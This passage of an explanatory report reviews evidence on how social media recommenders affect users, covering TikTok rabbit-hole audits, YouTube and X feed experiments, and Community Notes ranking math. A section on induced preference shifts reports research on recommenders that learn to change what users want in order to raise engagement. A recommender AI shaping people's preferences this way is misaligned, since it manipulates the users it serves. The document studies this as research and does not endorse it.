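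A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that keeps returning a user to one narrow and possibly harmful theme. The best-known recent evidence comes from Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), which tested TikTok in France with teenage accounts that showed an interest in sadness or mental health. According to Amnesty International, the accounts were shown videos romanticizing suicide within three to four hours. This finding bears on the EU's case over TikTok's rabbit holes. JURIST's *TikTok ‘rabbit holes’ still drive youth towards suicidal content* (2025) reports that Amnesty used three test accounts. That is enough to show that such a run is possible, but not how often it happens to real teenagers.

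Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran a more controlled test with 30 new TikTok accounts in the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help, such as "mental health advice". After that, a language model assessed each recommended video and set how long the account watched it. Some accounts watched mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds and skipped the rest, some did the reverse, and some watched everything for about seven seconds.

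| How the account behaved | Share of feed about mental health |
|---|---|
| Lingered on mental health videos | About 45% |
| Watched everything equally | About 16–20% |
| Skipped mental health videos | About 11–13% |

An account that saw 40 videos a day saw about 18 on mental health if it lingered on them and about five if it skipped them. The wording of the search hardly affected these totals, but it did affect the mix. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help saw more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those whose searches expressed distress saw more harmful ones. Every group saw some harmful videos, including videos about suicide and self-harm.

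That 45% includes professional advice and coping strategies, and most of it was not about suicide. The most common kinds of harmful video were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity". The labels are also rough. When a person checked 100 videos, the model scored only 65% on harmful content, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Every account began with a search, so the study doesn't show how many mental health videos a new account would have seen without one. Jamie and colleagues' conclusion that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed therefore doesn't quite follow.

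A larger audit suggests that searching for harmful topics affects the feed less than watching harmful videos does. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, collected 36,971 videos using accounts in France, Italy and Sweden. When the accounts searched for harmful topics, between 35% and 56% of the results were harmful. When they resumed scrolling, the share fell to about its level before the searches. These accounts moved on after a second or less, so they gave TikTok almost no sign of interest.

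Even without any searches, Saffari and Pierri classed between about 23% and 49% of recommended videos as harmful, depending on the country and the account's age. These figures are uncertain because they come from a language model whose agreement with human reviewers was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest category of harm for every country and account age was sexually suggestive videos, which few people have in mind when they worry about rabbit holes.

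This process is not specific to distressing content. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used bots with an interest in gaming, food or both. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) reports that feeds like these often narrow within about 200 videos. A system that shows more cooking videos to someone who lingers on them will also show more videos about despair to someone who lingers on those, unless its designers add an exception. However, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results from test accounts were hard to reproduce and quickly became outdated.

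In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025), chains of recommendations that started from videos about Taiwan's election or the South China Sea drifted towards cheerful entertainment.

### Separating the recommender from the user

A bot that follows every recommendation shows where the system leads, but not where the user would have gone without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found a way to compare the two. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of whom watched far-right news to varying degrees, from a panel that recorded Americans' desktop browsing in 2021 and 2022. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had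 watched. The others ignored the person and picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the video marked "up next". The researchers defined

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

If the person's videos average 0.20 on a scale of partisanship and the bot's average 0.12, the person's preference accounts for the 0.08 difference. A negative difference would mean that the recommender was pushing people toward more partisan videos than they would have chosen on their own.

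The gap was positive for all three rules, meaning that the recommendations were on average more moderate than the users, and it was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. It also stayed about the same from the first video to the sixtieth, whereas a rabbit hole should make the bots' videos more partisan over time. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

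This study is the best evidence that extreme viewing on YouTube mostly reflects what people choose, and it is much more persuasive than a bot study without a comparison. But it covers only political videos on desktop computers, after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. The findings may not apply to TikTok, which plays the next video automatically instead of having people pick from a list, as they do on YouTube's website. The study also doesn't cover self-harm or eating disorders, where an average matters less than what happens to a few vulnerable people.

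The real viewing histories include videos that people found through YouTube's recommendations. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the method would count that taste as the person's own preference.

### Whether the system changes what people want

Researchers call a change of this kind an induced preference shift. Maximizing the chance of the next click gives a system no incentive to cause one, but maximizing clicks over months might. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of varied news posts and, at first, only 20% of outraged posts, but after seeing ten outraged posts develops a taste for them and clicks on 60%. Over ten posts, varied news gets 3 clicks and outrage gets 2. Over a hundred, varied news gets 30 and outrage gets 56. A system that maximizes clicks over the hundred posts would therefore choose outrage, even without any concept of manipulation.

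David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike argued in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a recommender can end up changing its users to improve its own results, even if each model is trained only on immediate results. If an outer process keeps the versions that perform best over time, it can select the ones that changed their users in ways that raised performance. When the researchers added such a process to a simulated recommender, the simulated users' interests shifted further. A company that tests many versions of its feed and keeps those with the best long-term retention is arguably running such a process.

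Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to check for unsafe shifts in people's preferences before launch in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their method uses past data to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences, compares this with shifts that the designers consider safe, and penalizes the difference. In simulations, systems trained with the penalty avoided manipulative shifts and still got engagement. However, deciding which shifts are safe is as contestable as choosing a baseline for amplification.

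Recent closed-loop models, in which recommendations and opinions affect each other continuously, show how the choice of weights can matter. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model a platform that minimizes a cost. For one user and one topic, it simplifies to:

cost = −e·x·u + a·x² + d·(x − x₀)² + k·u²

Here x is the user's opinion, with 0 as neutral, x₀ is what that opinion would be without the recommender, and u is the slant of the recommendation. The weight e rewards engagement, which is assumed to be high when the opinion and the recommendation lean strongly the same way. The other weights penalize extreme opinions (a), drift from x₀ (d) and strongly slanted recommendations (k).

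For any given opinion, the recommendation with the lowest cost is u = ex/(2k). Putting this back into the formula, the reward from engagement grows as e²x²/(4k), while the penalties on opinion grow as (a + d)x². The penalties outweigh the reward only if

a + d > e²/(4k)

With k = 1 and an engagement weight of e = 2, the two penalties must add up to more than 1. Doubling e to 4 raises that threshold to 4, so if a platform values engagement twice as much, the penalties must be four times as large. If they are too small, the platform can lower its cost function by making opinions more extreme. In the full model, with many users and topics, opinions can then grow without limit, or no best recommendation may exist. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) gives worked examples of both failures.

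These results come from mathematics and simulation, and they are not evidence that a real feed has changed what anyone wants. Mariano and Frasca assume that extreme opinions produce more engagement, which is much of what a critic would need to prove. Designers can use the models to see which combinations of goals are dangerous.

Evidence from real people is indirect. The lasting rise in late-night use in the Chinese bedtime experiment could mean that the celebrity videos gave people a new taste, but Luo and colleagues think the system had detected one they already had. Allcott and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They paid people to use the apps less for three weeks, and those who did wanted the apps less afterwards. This shows that using the apps changes how much people want to use them, but not that ranking changes their opinions or interests.

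### Adolescents

Most public concern is about teenagers, but the experiments above studied adults. Allcott and colleagues found similar effects on use among participants under 30. They suggest that adolescents may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, but also that young people may gain more from social media because they rely on it for friendship and entertainment. In March 2026 jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, but one verdict can't establish the average effect on young people.

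There is fairly consistent evidence that telling TikTok a user is 13 does little to keep harmful videos away. Saffari and Pierri found only modest differences in exposure between ages in France and Sweden, and in Italy the 13-year-old accounts saw more harmful content than the 40-year-old ones. An earlier comparison by Eltaher and colleagues of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram found that accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful content sooner and more often than accounts registered as older users.

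Linking this exposure to harm is harder. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating disorder centre for children and adolescents, in which 59% said TikTok content had lowered their self-esteem. Their reports deserve attention because these patients are the people one would worry about, but the survey has no comparison group and relies on patients' own judgement of what affected them.

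Some of the strongest causal evidence of harm to young people concerns students slightly older than this. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. Facebook had no news feed then, so a ranking algorithm did not cause the harm. In the Instagram deactivation experiment, women aged 18 to 24 benefited most, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so the result is tentative and needs follow-up.

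For younger adolescents, researchers mostly have to follow the same children over time, and two large studies that did so have produced conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above the child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. One would expect this order if social media contributed to depression. But a University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng found no such pattern among about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, whom it followed over three school years. The team reported in January 2026 that heavier use did not predict more anxiety or depression a year later, for boys or for girls.

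Both studies compared each child with themselves over time, which removes fixed differences between children, such as family background. They can't rule out the effects of something else that changed at the same time as the child's use, such as bullying or a move to a new school. The children reported their own use, which people do inaccurately. Above all, both studies measured how much time children spent, not what the feeds showed them, so an hour of football clips counts the same as an hour of videos about self-harm.

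## Testing for effects on political beliefs

To test whether feeds change political beliefs, researchers have altered the ranking for random groups of adults, for days or months, and then asked everyone the same questions about politics. The three most important experiments seem to disagree. Removing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Turning on X's ranking moved some opinions to the right. Moving hostile political posts lower in people's X feeds made them warmer towards the other party after a week.

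The experiments differed in which political attitudes they measured. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, usually measured on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Issue polarization is how far apart the two sides are on policy. Someone can start to worry more about immigration without liking Democrats any less, so a feed could change one kind of attitude but not another.

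### Taking the ranking away on Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta to test a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. Meta invited users through a notice at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of volunteers had the chronological feed, while the others kept the ranked one.

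People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and uncivil content fell by almost half. The share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

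A finding of "no significant change" means little unless we know how large an effect the experiment could rule out. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) calculated that this experiment could rule out effects on affective polarization larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, which is tiny. He also notes that people answered the relevant questions after about six weeks on average, not three months.

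Two companion experiments on Facebook did not detectably change users' political attitudes. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In the other, they cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. People who saw no reshares did know slightly less about the news (by 0.07 SD).

One reason for the null result may be that the chronological feed showed people more politics and more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and these changes could have cancelled out. There was also little political content to reorder. According to Cunningham's figures, it made up 14% of what the comparison group saw on Facebook and 5% on Instagram. Most Americans had also made up their minds by October of an election year.

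### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

The ranked feed is the baseline in an experiment like this, and Meta changed it partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to hold back false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% from early November 2020 until the following March.

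Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological figure is 100, the ranked figure is about 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked figure by 24% for the whole study, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22%, not 41%. This correction is too large because the changes came nearly halfway through the experiment, and it is inexact because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. But it suggests that Facebook's ordinary ranking filtered out much less untrustworthy content than the study implied.

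The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They said their paper's conclusions still stood and that it had warned a different ranking might give different results. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

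Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw rather than what they believed, so their criticism doesn't overturn the null result on attitudes. But it does limit what that result means, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranking. If Facebook's normal ranking was polarizing people, the experiment was poorly timed to detect it.

Wagner called the study rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence. Two of the academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), reject a later claim that they had given industry partners control over how variables were coded, in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. Independence doesn't prevent a shifting baseline, though, since a platform can also change its ranking during a study it has no part in.

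### Turning the algorithm on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, didn't need X's permission to run their experiment, because X already let users choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they used. Of these, 76% used the ranked feed, X's default, and the rest used the chronological one. YouGov then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. 4,965 people finished, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

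This produced two experiments. In one, some people using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and in the other, some people using the ranked feed switched it off.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on ranked | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Agreement with Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
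| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The first row of percentages shows average scores. Each person got a score between 0 and 1 for how far their policy priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, matched those of Republicans. The rise from 37.8% to 42.5% is therefore a rise in the average score, not in the share of people who agree with Republicans.

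Switching the algorithm on raised the priorities score by 4.7 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It raised the share who found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) and the share with an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). These intervals are wide, and each true effect could be less than two points. All the questions on policy and current events combined show a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). This result is firmer because it doesn't depend on picking out particular answers.

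The algorithm had no detectable effect on party identification or affective polarization (the combined estimate was −0.004 SD). But people who switched it on moved to the right on some of that summer's news.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

In the table, only the people who stayed on the chronological feed gave noticeably different answers. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people who had switched it on answered much like those who had used it all along. This similarity would make sense if the algorithm had already affected the long-time users and the effect had lasted. The evidence is only suggestive, because people were not randomly assigned to the feeds they were using at the start.

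The part of the experiment that tested switching off was three times as large as the other part, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its null result. If switching off had undone the effect, the combined index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. It rose by 0.02 SD, and the published P value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 SD either way.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Political activists wrote 21.5% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the ranked one, while the share from news outlets fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%. X's algorithm therefore gave conservative posts a relative boost, but liberal posts still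 outnumbered them by nearly two to one.

People then followed some of the accounts they had been shown. Among those who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative activists, and there was no similar increase for liberal accounts.

These new follows also change the chronological feed. The researchers compared what both groups would have seen on the "Following" tab at the end of the study. For people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed, so much of the algorithm's earlier influence on their feed remained.

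This explains much of the difference between the X and Meta results. The Meta experiment switched ranking off for people who were used to it and found no effect, and the half of the X experiment that did the same also found none. Neither experiment changed affective polarization.

But nobody has shown that the accounts people follow explain the null result on Facebook, where people's networks in 2020 included many friends and relatives they hadn't found through the ranking. Political content was also more common on X, where it made up about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, compared with 14% on Facebook.

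Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow may also explain why leaving a platform can have political effects, since people who leave no longer see those accounts. They cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced polarization, but Cunningham notes that much of the 0.16 SD effect came from a question about which news people had recently seen. Without that question, the effect is half as large and no longer statistically significant. The study also found no significant effect on affective polarization.

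### Who the X result applies to

The 4.7-point effect was found only in the 24% who had been using the chronological feed, so it may not apply to everyone on X. These people had to choose that feed deliberately. On average they were slightly older than the others, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to remove such differences and got similar results, but they can't rule out differences they did not measure. For example, a desire for control might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

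The other 76% already had the algorithm on, so the experiment could not measure the effect of turning it on for them. Their first exposure may have been years earlier, under a different ranking and owner, and could have had a larger effect, a smaller one or none. If every chronological user in the sample had switched to the algorithm and nobody else had changed, the sample's average priorities score would have risen by only about 1.1 points (24% of 4.7).

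Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. Democrats barely moved, but the sample is too small to be sure of the difference. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collects comments from four outside academics, who praised the design but warned against applying the result to other countries or periods. One of them, the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán, noted that the result doesn't show how the algorithm affects people who are new to X. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and X has since replaced the ranking that was tested.

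The experiment found that X's ranking in 2023 favoured conservative posts and posts with far more likes and replies. This fits Gregor Wiedemann's argument that a model trained on engagement will favour right-wing accounts even if nobody designs it to. Twitter's ranking had also amplified most mainstream right-wing parties in 2020, before Elon Musk bought the company, which fits his explanation too. Walter Quattrociocchi, another of the four academics, also sees the political shift as a by-product of ranking for engagement, which could favour a different side in another country. But data on what a feed shows can't establish why those posts were chosen, so they don't rule out a deliberate choice by X.

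### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a whole feed changes many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, tested whether posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms make the people who see them more hostile.

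The researchers recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 whose X feeds contained at least some political posts. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For you" feed before it appeared and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post expressing four or more of these counted as hostile, and about one post in ten did.

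For the first three days, the extension did not change the order of posts. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one random group and added more of them for another. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and were chosen to match the reader's politics. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Three-quarters of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

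| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that American affective polarization grows by about two degrees in three years. Both intervals come close to zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone. The results are more persuasive together because the researchers registered their plans in advance and the two groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted.

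The size of the effects is harder to interpret. Removing nearly all the hostile posts had no larger effect than adding about a quarter, which is odd if the harm depends on how many such posts people see. The added posts may have had more impact because they matched the reader's politics, or the difference may be noise.

X could make any change to its own feed that the extension made, so about 2.5 degrees is the best estimate of a lower bound on its performative power, meaning how far it could move these users' feelings towards the other party in a week.

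The experiment doesn't show how long the change lasts. In short surveys placed inside the feed, people with fewer hostile posts reported feeling less angry (by 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by nearly 4), but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Warmth towards the other party wasn't measured again after that survey. The participants used X in a desktop browser in the months before an election, when hostile posts may have more effect.

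Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization after seven weeks, and Piccardi and colleagues found a two-degree change after one, but the studies tested different interventions. The first compared X's ranking with a chronological feed, which can also be hostile if the user follows hostile accounts. The second removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts, whoever wrote them. Hostile posts may well polarize people even if switching between two feeds that contain them has no measurable effect. The second study's result also makes reranking by content a possible feed design, more targeted than removing ranking altogether.

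### What individual experiments can't see

All three experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals and left everyone else's alone. That makes it possible to compare like with like, but it also hides any effect that reaches people through others. Suppose that a person's hostility, in points, is

hostility = base + 1 × (own feed is ranked) + 3 × (share of friends whose feeds are ranked)

The last term accounts for friends with ranked feeds, who see angrier posts and pass them on. If an experimenter removes ranking for a few people, nearly all the friends of both the treated and control groups still have it. The experiment therefore measures an effect of 1 point, although removing ranking for everyone would lower hostility by 4 points.

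The numbers are invented, but Iyer reports that Guess and colleagues suggested this problem as one reason for their null result, because people with the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds Facebook was ranking. The error could also be in the opposite direction if people react against what their friends share.

Effects on the people who produce political content are even harder to detect. In 2018, European parties told Facebook that its new ranking had pushed them towards posting attacks. If that was true, the attacks reached people with ranked feeds and people with chronological ones, so comparing the two groups would miss the effect. The political scientist Kevin Munger makes this objection to the Meta experiment, which could not vary the platform's history or its effects on creators.

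The same problem arises with journalists on X. The philosopher Belén Laspra told Science Media Centre Spain that about a fifth of American adults use X, but that the journalists and politicians among them bring arguments from the platform into newspapers and parliaments. If an editor runs a story because it is widely discussed on X, readers who have never opened the app are affected too. An experiment on X's users would either leave those readers out or count them as unaffected.

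Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media on polarization is probably 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments would measure, because they changed only part of one platform, for a few weeks, and for isolated people. The largest effect consistent with their results, 0.03 standard deviations (SD), would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD. American affective polarization has risen by about 1.1 SD since 1978, so social media could have had a large historical effect even if the experimental effect is very small.

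Failing to rule out a large effect isn't evidence of one, and Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of polarization in the United States. Polarization there was rising for some 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries with just as much social media show no consistent rise. Cable television and talk radio also reach large partisan audiences. This evidence concerns social media as a whole, mostly before ranked video feeds, and it can't isolate the effect of ranking. But it is a good reason not to assume the worst where the experiments leave gaps.

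Simulation is one way to study a change that affects everyone. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) presents a model of political debate on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. For each month, the model estimates which politicians' and news outlets' posts each user sees, based on how often those accounts post and what similar users retweeted. It then estimates which of those posts the user retweets, based on the user's past behaviour. Once the model roughly matched the real retweets, the researchers gave the simulated users a chronological feed.

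When all the simulated users had the chronological feed, they spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different political camps overlapped more. Both changes appeared in every month, and retweets fell modestly. An experiment on individuals could not have detected the change in overlap, because overlap is a property of the whole network.

The model reproduces how much people retweet (a correlation of 0.86 with the real data) better than how divided their audiences are (0.61), and it covers retweets, not beliefs. It also omits two of the most interesting possibilities, that politicians and news outlets adapt to the new feed and that users follow new accounts. In the model, politicians and outlets post exactly what they posted in reality, and users can retweet only accounts they retweeted the month before. New follows seem to have mattered a lot on X.

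Real experiments may become easier to run. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should make more use of services like Bluesky, where outsiders can build working feeds and change the ranking themselves. Researchers would know exactly which ranking they were testing, and no company could quietly alter it halfway through, as Meta did in 2020. They could also give the same feed to whole groups of friends, which would capture some of users' influence on each other. But Bluesky is small, and its users are not typical of Facebook's or even X's. Measuring the effects on newsrooms and political parties would require changing the ranking for a whole region and tracking the results for years, and on the largest platforms only the operator can do that.

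## Choosing and testing a different objective

A designer who wants a feed to pursue something besides engagement rarely has to rebuild it. The score is already a weighted sum, so a new aim can go in as one more term. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, do this for what users say they want. In simplified notation:

score = engagement score + w × v

Here v predicts how well an item matches the user's stated wishes, and w is a weight that the platform chooses.

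In the first example, with replies weighted at 10, invented post A scored 0.20 and invented post B scored 0.34. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that the user would call A worth seeing and a 30% chance for B. A ranks first once w, the weight on this prediction, exceeds 0.35, because A's lead of 0.4w is then larger than B's engagement lead of 0.14. The platform should then expect fewer replies, since the top post has a 1% chance of drawing one instead of 3%.

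A score's assigned weight can be a poor guide to how much it affects the ranking. Carroll and colleagues found that adding the two scores directly worked worse than ranking the items by each score and combining the ranks. They suspect this was because the two scores were spread out very differently. Deciding what v should measure is harder than deciding how to combine the scores.

### Asking users

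Facebook tried using survey answers for Reels, its feed of short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta showed surveys at random times in the feed, asking "How well does this video match your interests?" with five possible answers. A model trained on the answers can predict how a user would respond about videos they weren't asked about, so a small number of responses can influence every feed.

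Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports tests on more than 10 million users, some of whom got the new ranking while others kept the old one. High ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement also rose under the new objective, by 5.2%.

The better ratings are the least surprising result, because the model was built to produce them. The rise in engagement is more informative, since it suggests that the old ranking was missing videos people wanted to watch. Neither result shows that people were better off. For example, someone preoccupied with extreme dieting might truthfully say that a video about it matched their interests very well.

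*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on the experience of people who work on ranking at several platforms, reports that some models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention and others did not, depending on the question and on how the platform defined retention. Platforms also ask about whole sessions. YouTube, for example, asks whether today's homepage had too many clickbait videos. Those answers are closer to what a designer cares about, but they don't identify which of the fifty videos on the page caused the complaint.

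### Retention, repetition and variety

Long-term retention is the easiest alternative to persuade a company to adopt, because the company already wants its users to return. Clickbait may get clicks, but it shouldn't keep people coming back for a year. However, it is hard to tell how much any one post contributed to someone's return months later. People also return to things they would like to quit, as Allcott and colleagues found, and a system that maximizes retention would count much of that unwanted use as success. Retention also isn't much of a departure, since TikTok's leaked paper named it as a goal years ago. It seems more useful for detecting problems, such as a change that makes sessions longer but leads fewer people to come back.

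Limits on repetition are cruder and easier to check. In the January 2026 TikTok test, accounts that lingered on mental health videos saw about 18 of them in every 40 videos. A cap of one in ten would cut that to four, without anyone having to decide which were harmful. But the cap would also remove coping advice and irritate someone who wants to watch cooking videos all evening.

A penalty can have the same effect less abruptly. In Mariano and Frasca's model, quadrupling k, the penalty on strongly slanted recommendations, does as much to keep opinions from growing ever more extreme as halving the weight on engagement. A designer who can't persuade the company to value engagement less could raise k instead.

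The evidence that source diversity reduces polarization is weak, though the idea is popular with policymakers. When researchers cut content from like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third, users' attitudes didn't detectably change. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, note that diversity rules usually rely on labels such as genre or producer, while the harm in political content often lies in how it frames a subject. A rule that counts sources could therefore treat ten channels promoting the same conspiracy theory as diverse.

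### How bridging selects a Community Note

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

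In the pilot, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", which one large camp could supply by itself. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) dates the switch to bridging to 28 February 2022. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The constant μ reflects how generous raters are in general, and the user term iᵤ reflects how generous this user is. The viewpoint factors fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note term iₙ is the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoint.

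The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. People who tend to rate the same way end up on the same side. For a note to be published, its own term must be at least 0.40. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists further conditions, including that the note's viewpoint factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose raters belong to two camps, with a viewpoint factor of 1 in camp A and −1 in camp B. Let μ be 0.3 and every user term be 0. Two notes each get 100 ratings, and each rating is either "helpful" or "not helpful".

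| | Helpful, camp A | Helpful, camp B | Helpful overall | Note term | Viewpoint factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 91% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Note 2 | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Note 1's average rating is 1.0 in camp A and 0.1 in camp B. Its note term is the midpoint of the two averages minus the constant, 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.25, and its viewpoint factor is half the gap between them, 0.45. The formula then reproduces both averages, with 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1.0 for camp A and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.1 for camp B. The 84% rule would have published note 1 and rejected note 2. Bridging rejects note 1 and publishes note 2, and camp A gets no advantage from outnumbering camp B by nine to one.

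The real calculation also penalizes large values, and it penalizes the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoint factors. When only camp A has rated a note, the ratings can't show whether the note is good or merely partisan. The penalties then make the model attribute five times as much of the approval to shared viewpoint as to the note itself.

The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. By Laprevotte's calculation, it works as if each note started with about nine ratings that gave it no credit:

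note term = r × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings and r is the average approval left after removing the other terms. Note 2 has r = 0.5 and 100 ratings, which give it a term of 0.46, so X publishes it. With the same r but only 20 ratings, its term would be 0.34. It would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

### What the notes achieve, and how late

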